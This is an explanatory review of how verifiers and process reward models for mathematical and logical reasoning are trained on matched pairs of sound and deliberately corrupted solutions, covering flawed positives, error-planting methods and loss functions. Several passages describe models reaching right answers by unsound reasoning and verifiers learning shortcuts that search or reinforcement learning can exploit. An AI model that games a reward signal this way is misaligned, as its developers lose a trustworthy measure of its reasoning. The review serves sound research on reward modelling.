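# Training Verifiers on Matched Pairs of Correct and Corrupted Reasoning

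## Why is the final answer a weak guide for training a verifier?

A verifier is a model that scores whether a solution to a problem, or a step in it, is correct. The solutions usually come from a large language model, which answers a question in mathematics or logic by writing a reasoning chain, the steps from the question to a final answer. A chain can read well and still be wrong, and people cannot check millions of them by hand, so developers train verifiers to do it.

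Developers use verifiers to choose among sampled solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In the first use, called Best-of-N, a language model writes N solutions to the same question and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. In the second, the verifier scores a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. A reward model is any model whose scores are used to rank outputs or train another model. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

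Verifiers that judge each step and verifiers that judge only the final answer both learn from labelled solutions, but step labels cost far more. Someone who knows the subject has to read the steps to label them. If the question has a known answer, a program can label the outcome by comparing the solution's final answer with it.

### Labelling by the final answer

The usual method for training a verifier goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They briefly trained a GPT-3 model on 7,500 of the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the reference. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that mark from the question and the solution. At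 test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem, which raised accuracy by about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Those models are long obsolete, but the labelling rule is still in use, sometimes indirectly. Math-Shepherd, which labels steps without human readers, rates a step by whether continuations from it reach the reference answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that training data built this way can let bad reasoning through. Scoring steps is therefore not enough for a process reward model (PRM) to avoid the problem.

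Cobbe and colleagues themselves noted that the rule marks some solutions correct even though they reach the right answer by bad reasoning. These solutions are called flawed positives. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a short example, which they chose because it is especially bad. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and answers 12. Because 12 is right, the rule marks the whole solution correct, and training raises the verifier's score for it.

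Even if no examples were mislabelled, a verifier could fit the labels perfectly by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without checking any of the steps. Cobbe and colleagues saw hints of this. With few training problems, their verifiers gave no benefit, and they suspected that the models were overfitting to the correct answers before learning anything general about correct reasoning. A small verifier also did well at ranking a much larger model's solutions, which they took as a sign that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". When the smaller of their two main verifiers had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, accuracy began to fall, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that scores well. Reinforcement learning against a verifier is a much more intensive search for such solutions.

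### How many right answers rest on bad reasoning

Counting flawed positives requires human readers, so Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators check 200 right-answer solutions from each of ten models on GSM8K. They found at least one reasoning error in 11.4% of the solutions from a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, and in 19.8% of those from a model trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%), so comparing only their answers would have missed the difference. The annotators disagreed a good deal, though. Counting only errors that both readers marked lowers the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting errors that either marked raises it to 31.7%.

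Solutions that reach the right answer are more likely to contain a faulty step when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model-written solutions with annotated errors, the share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step is 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (high-school competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad problems).

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a model reasons soundly on a question, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The flawed share of right answers is then

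(1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β).

Suppose, for illustration, that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α = 0.95 and flawed reasoning does so with probability β = 0.1. If a model reasons soundly on four problems in five, about 3% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly on only one in five, the share rises to about 30%, even though β is unchanged. Answer labels are therefore least reliable on problems where the model usually reasons badly, which is where a developer most needs a verifier.

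In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad mathematics, human graders also often found correct final answers with unsound reasoning. They judged just 3.8% of a DeepSeek model's solutions fully correct. Two fallacies, proving a general claim from a few examples and settling on an answer by trial and error, were more common in solutions that gave a final answer.

Drawing more samples does not fix this problem. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to rank Best-of-N samples on problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and then checked the selected solutions by hand. As N grew, answer-only accuracy and hand-checked accuracy both rose, but the gap between them remained.

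*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, and collected four solutions to each of 170 competition and textbook-style problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, which four PhD students tested and refined against the solutions. They labelled 403 solutions with right answers and found flaws in 152 of them (38%). The study sorts the flaws into six types.

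| Type of flaw | How the answer still comes out right | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and x happens not to be 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, as when striking out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model checks a few cases and asserts a general rule, which is true | 21 |
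| Miracle Steps | After confused or invalid work, the correct expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the optimal one is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The model finds −5 where it should find 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws are not equally serious. A student who forgets to exclude zero has still more or less solved the problem, but with Miracle Steps the written reasoning seems to have nothing to do with the answer. To find out where the answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model respond without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other flawed positives. They think memorization from pretraining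 probably contributed, but acknowledge that the link is a correlation.

Leading models of September 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet fell in between. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the team had picked questions on which every right answer from its own small model had flawed reasoning, and because o4-mini wrote so tersely that the annotators had trouble judging its reasoning.

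### Does rewarding answers teach sound reasoning anyway?

There is a reasonable case that training on final answers can teach a verifier to judge reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on final-answer labels, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. When used to choose among samples, the model cut reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers from 11.4% to 4.4%. A process reward model trained on human step labels did only slightly better, at 3.5%. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that the outcome model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer.

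According to that explanation, the result depends on problems where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer, and on a verifier that cannot easily produce the answer unaided. The first condition fits GSM8K much better than Omni-MATH, and a verifier built on a model that recalls competition answers without any reasoning does not meet the second. Uesato and colleagues themselves warned against generalizing the result.

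Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, put the optimistic case into mathematics. They study the setting where the reward is simply a check of the final answer. For each question the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution's "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it, is its reward minus the group's average reward μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. In the notation above, μ = pα + (1 − p)β. For large groups the expected advantage of a sound chain is therefore

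(α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

and that of an unsound chain is −p(α − β)/σ. As long as α is greater than β, meaning that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, training on answers alone makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

Every solution with the right answer has the same advantage, (1 − μ)/σ, whether or not its reasoning is sound. When a model can recall the answer, β comes close to α and the push towards sound reasoning weakens. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce flawed reasoning.

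Their experiments support both claims. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a correct answer and reasoning that passed inspection. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers beat the same model before that training on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even when each had 1,024 attempts. When they repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model inspected the reasoning by voting several times on each solution, with human spot checks, so the exact levels deserve some caution.

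Results outside mathematics are less encouraging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles and symbol manipulation. They measured the causal importance and sufficiency of the model's reasoning chains before and after training. For causal importance, they cut the chain short at every point and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to write. For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the chain, gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without, and checked whether it reached the same answer both times.

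Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where training had lifted accuracy by more than 50 points. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, learned the task about as well. Neither measurement tests whether each step is valid, and a chain can pass the sufficiency test with steps missing. But they do show that answer scores can rise even when the model does not use its reasoning and a reader cannot follow it. Yu and colleagues repaired much of this by first fine-tuning on as few as 64 worked examples from a stronger model, or by adding either measurement to the reward.

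### Paying for the reasoning directly

Mang and colleagues tried to reward the reasoning itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw. It then graded sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the grades. This rubric reward model replaced the answer check in reinforcement learning. The share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50, while harmless slips of the "outcome irrelevance" type rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer and more explicit derivations.

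After rubric training, the human annotators found flaws in 153 of the 457 solutions with right answers, or 33%, down from the earlier 38%. The model produced more sound solutions (304, up from 251) but no fewer flawed ones. The count of Miracle Steps also excludes any solution to which Gemini had given full marks, so it misses the flaws a rubric reward could not have caught. The gain therefore looks real but smaller than the headline figures, and it required a strong outside model to write a marking scheme for every problem.

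Another approach is to change what the verifier compares. For the mask problem, it could be given two solutions that both end in 12, one sound and one with a false step, and trained to score the sound one higher. A verifier that looked only at the question and the final answer would have to give both the same score, so it could do no better than chance. A matched pair is two solutions to the same question, one sound and one flawed, that are otherwise as alike as possible. If both also end in the same final answer, they are an answer-matched pair.

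Even when the final answer doesn't reveal which solution is flawed, a verifier may not learn to follow the reasoning. Flawed solutions are often made by asking a language model to corrupt sound ones, which may leave traces. For example, the flawed version may be longer or contain phrases that its author would not otherwise use. Instead of checking the reasoning, a verifier can learn to rely on shortcuts like these, which separate good from bad solutions in the training data but aren't about correctness.

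## How are matched pairs of sound and flawed solutions made?

Developers usually start with a sound solution, which they take from a dataset of worked problems or generate with a program that can prove each step. The flawed solution takes more work because it should contain an error at a known place and otherwise stay close to the original. Most developers use planted errors, which they insert on purpose. The alternative is to search for natural errors, which a model or a person made unprompted.

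### What a planted error does to the final answer

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 20 pens. How many are left? A sound solution has two steps, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 20 = 76. If a developer plants an error in the multiplication, say by changing 96 to 98, they then have to decide what to do with the subtraction.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 20 = 76 | 76 |
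| Edit one step only | 12 × 8 = 98 | 96 − 20 = 76 | 76 |
| Propagate the error | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 20 = 78 | 78 |
| Let two errors cancel | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 22 = 76 | 76 |

If the developer edits only the first step, both solutions still end in 76, so the pair is answer-matched. But in the flawed solution, the subtraction now starts from 96 even though the first step gave 98. A verifier could reject the solution because of that mismatch, without computing 12 × 8. Checking that numbers carry over is part of checking reasoning, but it does little to catch a model that miscalculates and then uses its wrong result.

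Recomputing the subtraction removes the mismatch. This produces a propagated corruption, in which every step after the planted error follows from the wrong value. The solution reads like a natural mistake, and only the planted step is wrong. But the answer is now 78, so a verifier that can solve the problem itself can reject the solution without checking the multiplication. Training on such pairs therefore has much of the same weakness as training on answer labels.

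The developer can restore the correct answer, 76, by adding a second error, such as subtracting 22 instead of 20. The steps are then consistent with each other, but 22 contradicts the question. A verifier could learn to compare the numbers in a solution with those in the question and never check the product. The pair also no longer isolates a single mistake.

The same trade-off arises in most calculations. The final answer is f(x), where x is the value the developer corrupts and f is all the later steps. If f gives different outputs for different inputs, as subtracting 20 does, changing x changes the answer. To keep the original answer, the developer has to either leave the old x in the later steps, which makes the solution inconsistent, or alter f, which adds a second error.

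For some problems, the propagated version can be both consistent and answer-matched. If the question were whether the shop has more than 50 pens left, 76 and 78 would both lead to "yes". Rounding and multiple-choice answers can have the same effect. Another option is to corrupt the reason for a value without changing the value. A solution that begins "there are 8 boxes with 12 pens in each, so 96 pens" misreads the question but reaches 76 with no other fault. Many natural flawed positives also have a correct value and a bad justification, but a program that only edits numbers cannot produce them.

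### Editing numbers and symbols by rule

The easiest way to plant an error is with a short program. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024), an early example, replaces a number in an equation with another from the same problem or with a random one. It also presents later or unrelated steps as if they came next. The result is labeled flawed only because the program changed something, and a change can be harmless. Changing 2 + 2 to 2 × 2, for example, still gives 4.

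In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) based their edits on a model's actual mistakes. They collected 601 wrong solutions from a one-billion-parameter model and sorted the errors into six types: miscalculations, invented numbers, wrong operators, valid numbers in the wrong place, unnecessary operations and missing operations. About 94% of the wrong solutions fit at least one type. A program then inserted errors of these types into GSM8K solutions by altering the first or last equation and recalculating whatever depended on it. It could handle 6,913 of the 7,473 solutions. The rest skipped or implied steps, so the program could not trace the changed number through the later equations.

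Recalculating the later steps keeps them consistent with the error and takes almost no extra work, provided that the solutions spell out their equations. The edits can still look odd. In one illustration, a miscalculation turns 12 students into 10.41722 students, and a verifier could reject that solution just because the number of students must be whole.

In the wrong solutions that Misra and colleagues read, early errors typically carried through to the end, which is a reason to propagate planted errors too. They also made a version with right answers by propagating the error and then pasting in the original answer. For the pens, this would give 12 × 8 = 98, then 98 − 20 = 78, then a final answer of 76. This only moves the inconsistency to the last line. That did not matter for their study, which tested whether reinforcement learning can rescue a solver fine-tuned on bad examples, but a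 reward model trained on similar data could learn to rely on that inconsistency. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward model with number and symbol corruptions of expert solutions.

Models trained on simple edits can miss other kinds of error, as results from a related task show. In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, means the same as its English original. They made one set of flawed statements using rule-based edits, such as changing constants and exponents or negating equalities. The model trained on this set flagged only 5.3% of the flawed statements in the test set, although 96.8% of its flags were right. A model trained on errors introduced by a language model flagged 83.6%, and 93.2% of its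 flags were right. The same language model produced the test errors, which favours the second training set. Even so, the first model seems to have learned to recognize the edits and very little about meaning.

### Asking a language model to plant the error

Rules cannot easily produce a false assumption or a misread sentence. People can write such errors, just as programmers have put bugs into code, but their time is expensive. A language model can write them cheaply in almost any subject. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct receives a complete solution, selects a step where an error would fit, and rewrites it. Each prompt offers two error types, drawn at random from a list of five, so that the model does not keep making the same kind of mistake. The list includes contradicting an earlier step, stating a false fact and misinterpreting the question.

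In the basic form of this method, the label is reliable only if the model followed its instructions. The rewritten step may still be correct, or the model may have introduced a second error elsewhere. Developers have tried several checks for these problems.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to plant an error at a chosen step, carry its effects forward, and write an analysis of the step. If the analysis disagrees with the intended label, *GPRM* prompts the model to correct itself. This makes the training data look consistent, but it discards evidence that the planted error may have failed. If the step is still sound and the model correctly approves it, the prompt can lead the model to invent a fault.

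The answer problem is clear in Zhang and colleagues' second round of training, which uses PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels on the steps, in which each solution stops at its first error. A language model completes the flawed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues keep only completions that end in a wrong answer. Their verifier reads the steps after the one it scores, so it sees the wrong answer. The prompt in *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) similarly gives a model the correct answer and tells it to continue logically from an error while avoiding that answer.

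In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead withhold the answer from the reward model. Their dataset covers 6,000 problems, half in grade-school mathematics and half in programming. Each problem comes with a sound piece of reasoning and several flawed versions, whose faults range from arithmetic slips to missing edge cases. A second language model grades every version on five criteria, so an attempted corruption that left the reasoning sound can still get a high grade if that model judges it correctly. Removing the answer does not always hide it, because the last step of the reasoning may already give it, as 98 − 20 = 78 does in the problem about the pens.

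A more thorough fix is to compare single steps. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific calculations. GPT-5.2 proposes a different formula from the same field, or replaces a quantity with another that has the same unit, such as the final velocity with the initial velocity. An algebra program then recalculates the result. The flawed step has correct arithmetic and units, so a verifier has to judge whether the formula or quantity belongs there. Since the pair ends at that step, nobody has to decide how to handle later steps.

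Zi and colleagues made 140,000 flawed steps this way, and as many sound ones. The algebra program guarantees that the calculation is correct, but not that the new formula is wrong for the problem. They relied on GPT-5.2 to judge that, and to judge the sound steps. They suggest that random swaps of quantities with the same unit could replace the language model. That would save money, but some swaps would presumably not introduce an error.

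Wang and colleagues began with 17,825 correct Lean translations and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors in them from a list of 28 types.

| Stage | Flawed statements left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude plants an error | 70,832 | 100% |
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 56,673 | 80.0% |
| Claude classifies the error afresh and the label holds up | 52,521 | 74.1% |

Most of the losses at the second stage came from differences between versions of Lean, so they are a poor measure of Claude's skill at planting errors. Review by human experts is a better test. The experts accepted 188 of 240 planted errors (78.3%), so roughly one in five was not what Claude intended, at least before filtering. They also accepted 207 of 240 labels from the second classification (86.2%). A separate spot check of 200 statements found the right error type in 98%, which looks high compared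 with the experts' figures. The error rate might be higher or lower for ordinary reasoning chains, which have no compiler to remove malformed examples.

Some researchers train a model specifically to write convincing mistakes. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), by Di, Han and colleagues, the training reverses the usual reward. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns

1 + λ₁r + λ₂c,

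where r is a reward model's score, c is a language model's rating of the reasoning, and the two λ values are weights. A right answer earns only λ₂c, and bad formatting earns −1. The generator is thus under pressure to be wrong and to look right.

The method's flawed solutions scored nearly as high as correct ones on the reward model, while ordinary wrong samples mostly scored far lower. These scores are weaker evidence of plausibility than they seem, because the same reward model supplied part of the training signal. Di and colleagues used the flawed solutions as rejected examples when training solvers. In their main table, this raised average scores by 0.24 to 0.55 points over reinforcement learning alone, although the abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%. The method has two drawbacks for training a verifier: all the flawed solutions end in wrong answers, and nobody knows where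 the first error is, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from the question and the steps before it.

### Corrupting a chain of formal logic

A program that can prove things can also establish that a step does not follow. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build their pairs around this idea. Each example is a tuple

(G, C⁺, C⁻, k, e),

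which consists of a goal G, a correct chain C⁺, a corrupted chain C⁻, the position k of the first error, and the error type e. The chains have to be identical before step k. Step k of the corrupted chain must not follow from what comes before it, and the later steps must take the corrupted result into account.

The program first builds the correct chain. It works backwards from the conclusion using rule templates, such as "if A, then B" or "exactly one of A and B is true", while a symbolic prover confirms each step. The program then picks a step and an error that fits the rule used there. For example, if exactly one of A and B is true, and A is false, then B must be true. A corrupted step could treat the rule as if A and B had to match, and conclude that B is false.

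The prover then tries to derive the corrupted conclusion from the original steps before k. If it succeeds, the planted error is not actually an error, and the program discards the example. This check distinguishes the method from others, and it means no language model has to confirm the label. If the example passes, the program recomputes the later steps using the corrupted conclusion.

This check cannot cover every type of error, because a step may reach a true conclusion by using a rule backwards or by relying on a fact that the chain has not yet established. For these structural errors, the program instead checks the direction of the rule and the order of the steps. Structural errors make up about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples. Some are debatable, because in 5.9% of the examples the "error" is a repeat of an earlier step, which is useless but still follows from the steps before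 it.

Finally, a language model turns both chains into prose. It invents a short background story and assigns two sentences to each symbol, one for when the symbol is true and one for when it is false. Both chains use the same story and sentences, so they should differ in reasoning but not in wording. Flawed steps must also avoid words that would reveal the label, such as "mistake" or "invalid".

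In Chi and Wang's pairs, the corrupted chain may keep the correct chain's final conclusion or change it, and two examples they print in full show both outcomes. In one, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the correct chain has seven steps. The corrupted chain omits the fourth and goes straight to a conclusion that depends on it, but everything it concludes is true and it ends in the same place. In the other, about a scientist called London, the error is in the last step and reverses the conclusion. Because the verifier's training prompt includes the goal, a verifier could find this flaw by comparing the last sentence with the goal. Chi and Wang do not report what share of pairs keep their conclusion.

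Chi and Wang label every step after the first error as wrong, because it builds on a chain that already contains an error. In the baker's story, the correct and corrupted chains end with the same two steps, but those steps have opposite labels. To label them correctly in both chains, a verifier has to check whether an earlier step is missing.

Chi and Wang tested the resulting verifiers by using them to select the best of eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. A solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. The table gives the reported averages over seven logic and language benchmarks.

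| How the solution was chosen | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without verifier training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison verifier | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Verifier trained on the matched pairs | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer among the eight | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Perfect choice | 0.860 | 0.800 |

Training on the pairs clearly helped relative to the base models, but the margin over the best comparison verifier is small, especially for Qwen, where it is half a percentage point. For Llama, the comparison with majority voting is also uncertain. The seven scores for voting average 0.609, not the reported 0.574, and 0.609 would beat the trained verifier. At least one of the scores must be wrong, because voting gets 0.720 on a test of temporal reasoning and cannot beat the perfect choice, which gets only 0.604.

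The Llama verifier improved with more data, averaging 0.545 with 5,000 training examples and 0.591 with 20,000. Chi and Wang also tested it on the mathematical solutions in ProcessBench, where the F1 score combines accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at recognizing sound ones. The average F1 rose from 4.1 for the base model to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of what the verifier learned from logic puzzles evidently carried over to mathematics, but 19.2 is a low score. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on mathematical solutions with automatic labels, scores 31.5 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

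A third experiment tested general-purpose models on 100 of the synthetic chains, each seven to ten steps long. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of chains. The figures were 86.6% and 57.5% for GPT-5, and 47.9% and 16.0% for GPT-4o. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error requires more than ordinary step classification.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the numbers. The gap may exist only because one wrong judgement is enough to miss the first error. To find a first error at step five, a model has to judge five steps in a row correctly. If each model's mistakes were independent, Gemini would do this 0.941⁵ = 74% of the time and GPT-5 would do it 49% of the time, and both did better than that.

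Relying on the prover's guarantee limits the training data to a narrow range of errors. Just over half of the training examples involve confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss many errors in open-ended reasoning, and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical form.

### Collecting natural flawed positives

Developers can also use errors that models make on their own. They sample many solutions to a question, keep those with the right final answer, and look for unsound reasoning among them. They then pair a flawed solution with a sound one to the same question, so the answers match and the error is natural. They don't have to choose between a consistent chain and a matching answer, because the model has already produced both.

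It is easy to check that a flawed solution reaches the correct answer, but harder to confirm that its reasoning is flawed. *FAPO* (2025) gives a judge model the question, the correct answer and the solution in numbered paragraphs, and asks for the first paragraph with an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) explicitly instructs its judge to mark flawed reasoning as flawed even if the answer is right, and to count guesses and skipped steps as flaws. Knowing the correct answer helps a judge catch ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't help with these solutions because they all reach that answer. Human readers are expensive, and Uesato and colleagues found that they often disagree.

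Flawed positives can also be scarce. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked solutions to 500 MATH problems and almost never found one where only the answer or only the reasoning was correct. ProcessBench's rate of flawed positives on MATH was much higher, at 18.8%. Different models wrote the solutions, and ProcessBench's human annotators may have been stricter than Gemini, so a developer cannot assume either rate.

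A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. If a share q of right-answer solutions is flawed, then n of them include at least one sound and one flawed solution with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ.

ProcessBench reports that the reasoning is flawed in 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. At these rates, eight right-answer solutions to a question would include both a sound and a flawed one about 25% of the time for GSM8K and 99% of the time for Omni-MATH. The true chances are lower because flawed solutions cluster on particular questions. Harder questions yield more pairs from the same number of right answers, but models need more attempts to reach those answers, and judges find the reasoning harder to assess.

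Natural pairs are also less closely matched. One solution to the pen problem might multiply 12 by 8 while another adds 8 twelve times, so the two would differ in length and method as well as soundness. A developer could get a closer match by asking a language model to repair the flawed solution, but then the sound solution, rather than the flawed one, would contain traces of editing.

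## What does training on pairs teach that single labels do not?

A developer can train a verifier on matched pairs in two ways. The verifier can learn from each solution separately, using that solution's label, or from the difference between the two solutions' scores. The developer chooses between these by choosing the loss, which is the number that training minimizes.

### Two losses

Write r(x, y) for the score that a verifier gives to solution y of question x, or r for short. Binary cross-entropy deals with one solution at a time. If z is 1 for a sound solution and 0 for a flawed one, the loss is

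−z log σ(r) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r)).

The function log is the natural logarithm, and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when a sound solution gets a probability near 1 or a flawed one gets a probability near 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes applying this loss to each step as the common way to train process reward models.

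The pairwise loss is

−log σ(r(good) − r(bad)),

where r(good) and r(bad) are the scores of the sound and the flawed solution to the same question. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which the chance that one side wins depends only on the gap between the two sides' strengths. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes training with this loss as logistic regression on score differences.

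The two losses can disagree about which verifier is better:

| Score of sound solution | Score of flawed solution | Pairwise loss | Cross-entropy, both solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.31 | 4.02 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.95 |

A verifier that scores the correct solution 5 and the flawed one 4 ranks them correctly, yet its cross-entropy is about twice that of a verifier that scores them −0.5 and 0.5 and ranks them incorrectly. Only the ranking matters for Best-of-N, but scoring a flawed solution 4 is a serious mistake when the verifier is used to decide whether to accept a single solution.

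### Why shared features cancel

Suppose the score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features of the question and solution:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

One feature might be the solution's length, another whether its arithmetic is right, and another whether it ends in 76. Let δᵢ be the value of feature i in the sound solution minus its value in the flawed one. The score gap is then m = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, and the loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the derivative of m with respect to wᵢ is δᵢ. By the chain rule,

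∂loss/∂wᵢ = −σ(−m) δᵢ.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same expression, up to a constant, for a method that trains language models directly on preferences. Features differ only in δᵢ, because the factor σ(−m) is the same for all of them. That factor is close to 1 when the verifier scores the corrupted reasoning far above the correct reasoning, ½ when the scores tie, and close to 0 when it scores the correct reasoning far higher.

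If a feature has the same value in both solutions, δᵢ is zero and training does not change its weight. This applies to features of the question, any opening steps the solutions share and, in an answer-matched pair, the final answer. Any feature that differs in a consistent direction across pairs gains weight, whether it reflects the validity of the reasoning or a trace of the editing.

A neural network can combine features nonlinearly. For example, both solutions may contain the answer 76, even though it contradicts the line above in only one of them. But part of the argument holds for any verifier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a question leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, even if that amount depends on something the responses share.

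Training on answer-matched pairs may therefore leave a verifier's existing bias toward right answers in place. Suppose a verifier starts training with a bias that adds ten points to any solution with the right answer. Both solutions in each pair get the ten points, so the loss is the same with or without the bias. Training on these pairs doesn't teach the verifier to rely on the answer, but it doesn't correct that reliance either. The bias may still be there when the verifier later ranks solutions with different answers. Cross-entropy on the same pairs would work against the bias, because half of the solutions that receive the extra points are labeled "flawed".

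Some of the benefit of matched pairs therefore comes from the data and does not require a pairwise loss. *PairCFR* (2024) analyses text classifiers trained on sentences and minimally edited versions with the opposite label, and similarly finds that ordinary cross-entropy already shifts weight towards the edited features and away from the unchanged ones.

The pairwise loss makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose sound solutions run from 20 to 200 words, and corrupting one always adds two words. The verifier can then learn almost nothing about a single solution's label from its length, unless it can predict how long the original was. Within a pair, though, the longer solution is always the flawed one. For the same reason, pairing makes both subtle errors and subtle traces of the corruption process easier to detect.

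### When an editing trace beats validity

Consider a verifier with two cues, each of which points to one solution in every pair as the sound one. The first is its own reading of the reasoning, which picks the right solution in 75% of pairs. The second is an editing trace, which picks the right one in 95%. Assume that the cues make their mistakes independently. The pairwise loss is then lowest when the weight on each cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

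- validity: ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- editing trace: ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The trace and validity cues disagree in 27.5% of pairs. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.10, the trace determines the ranking in all of them, so the verifier ranks every pair as it would without the validity cue. It is right on 95% of pairs made in the same way, but only 50% of the time on solutions where the trace is random. Using validity alone would give 75% there.

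More training pairs would not help, because these weights are already the best possible for the data. Accuracy would be 95% on a held-out test set made by the same process, so the test would not reveal the problem. A weaker trace would help. If it pointed to the right solution in only 70% of pairs, its weight would be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, validity would determine the choice in every pair, and accuracy would be 75% with or without the trace. But two independent traces of 70% have a combined weight of 1.69, which is enough to override validity whenever the two traces agree.

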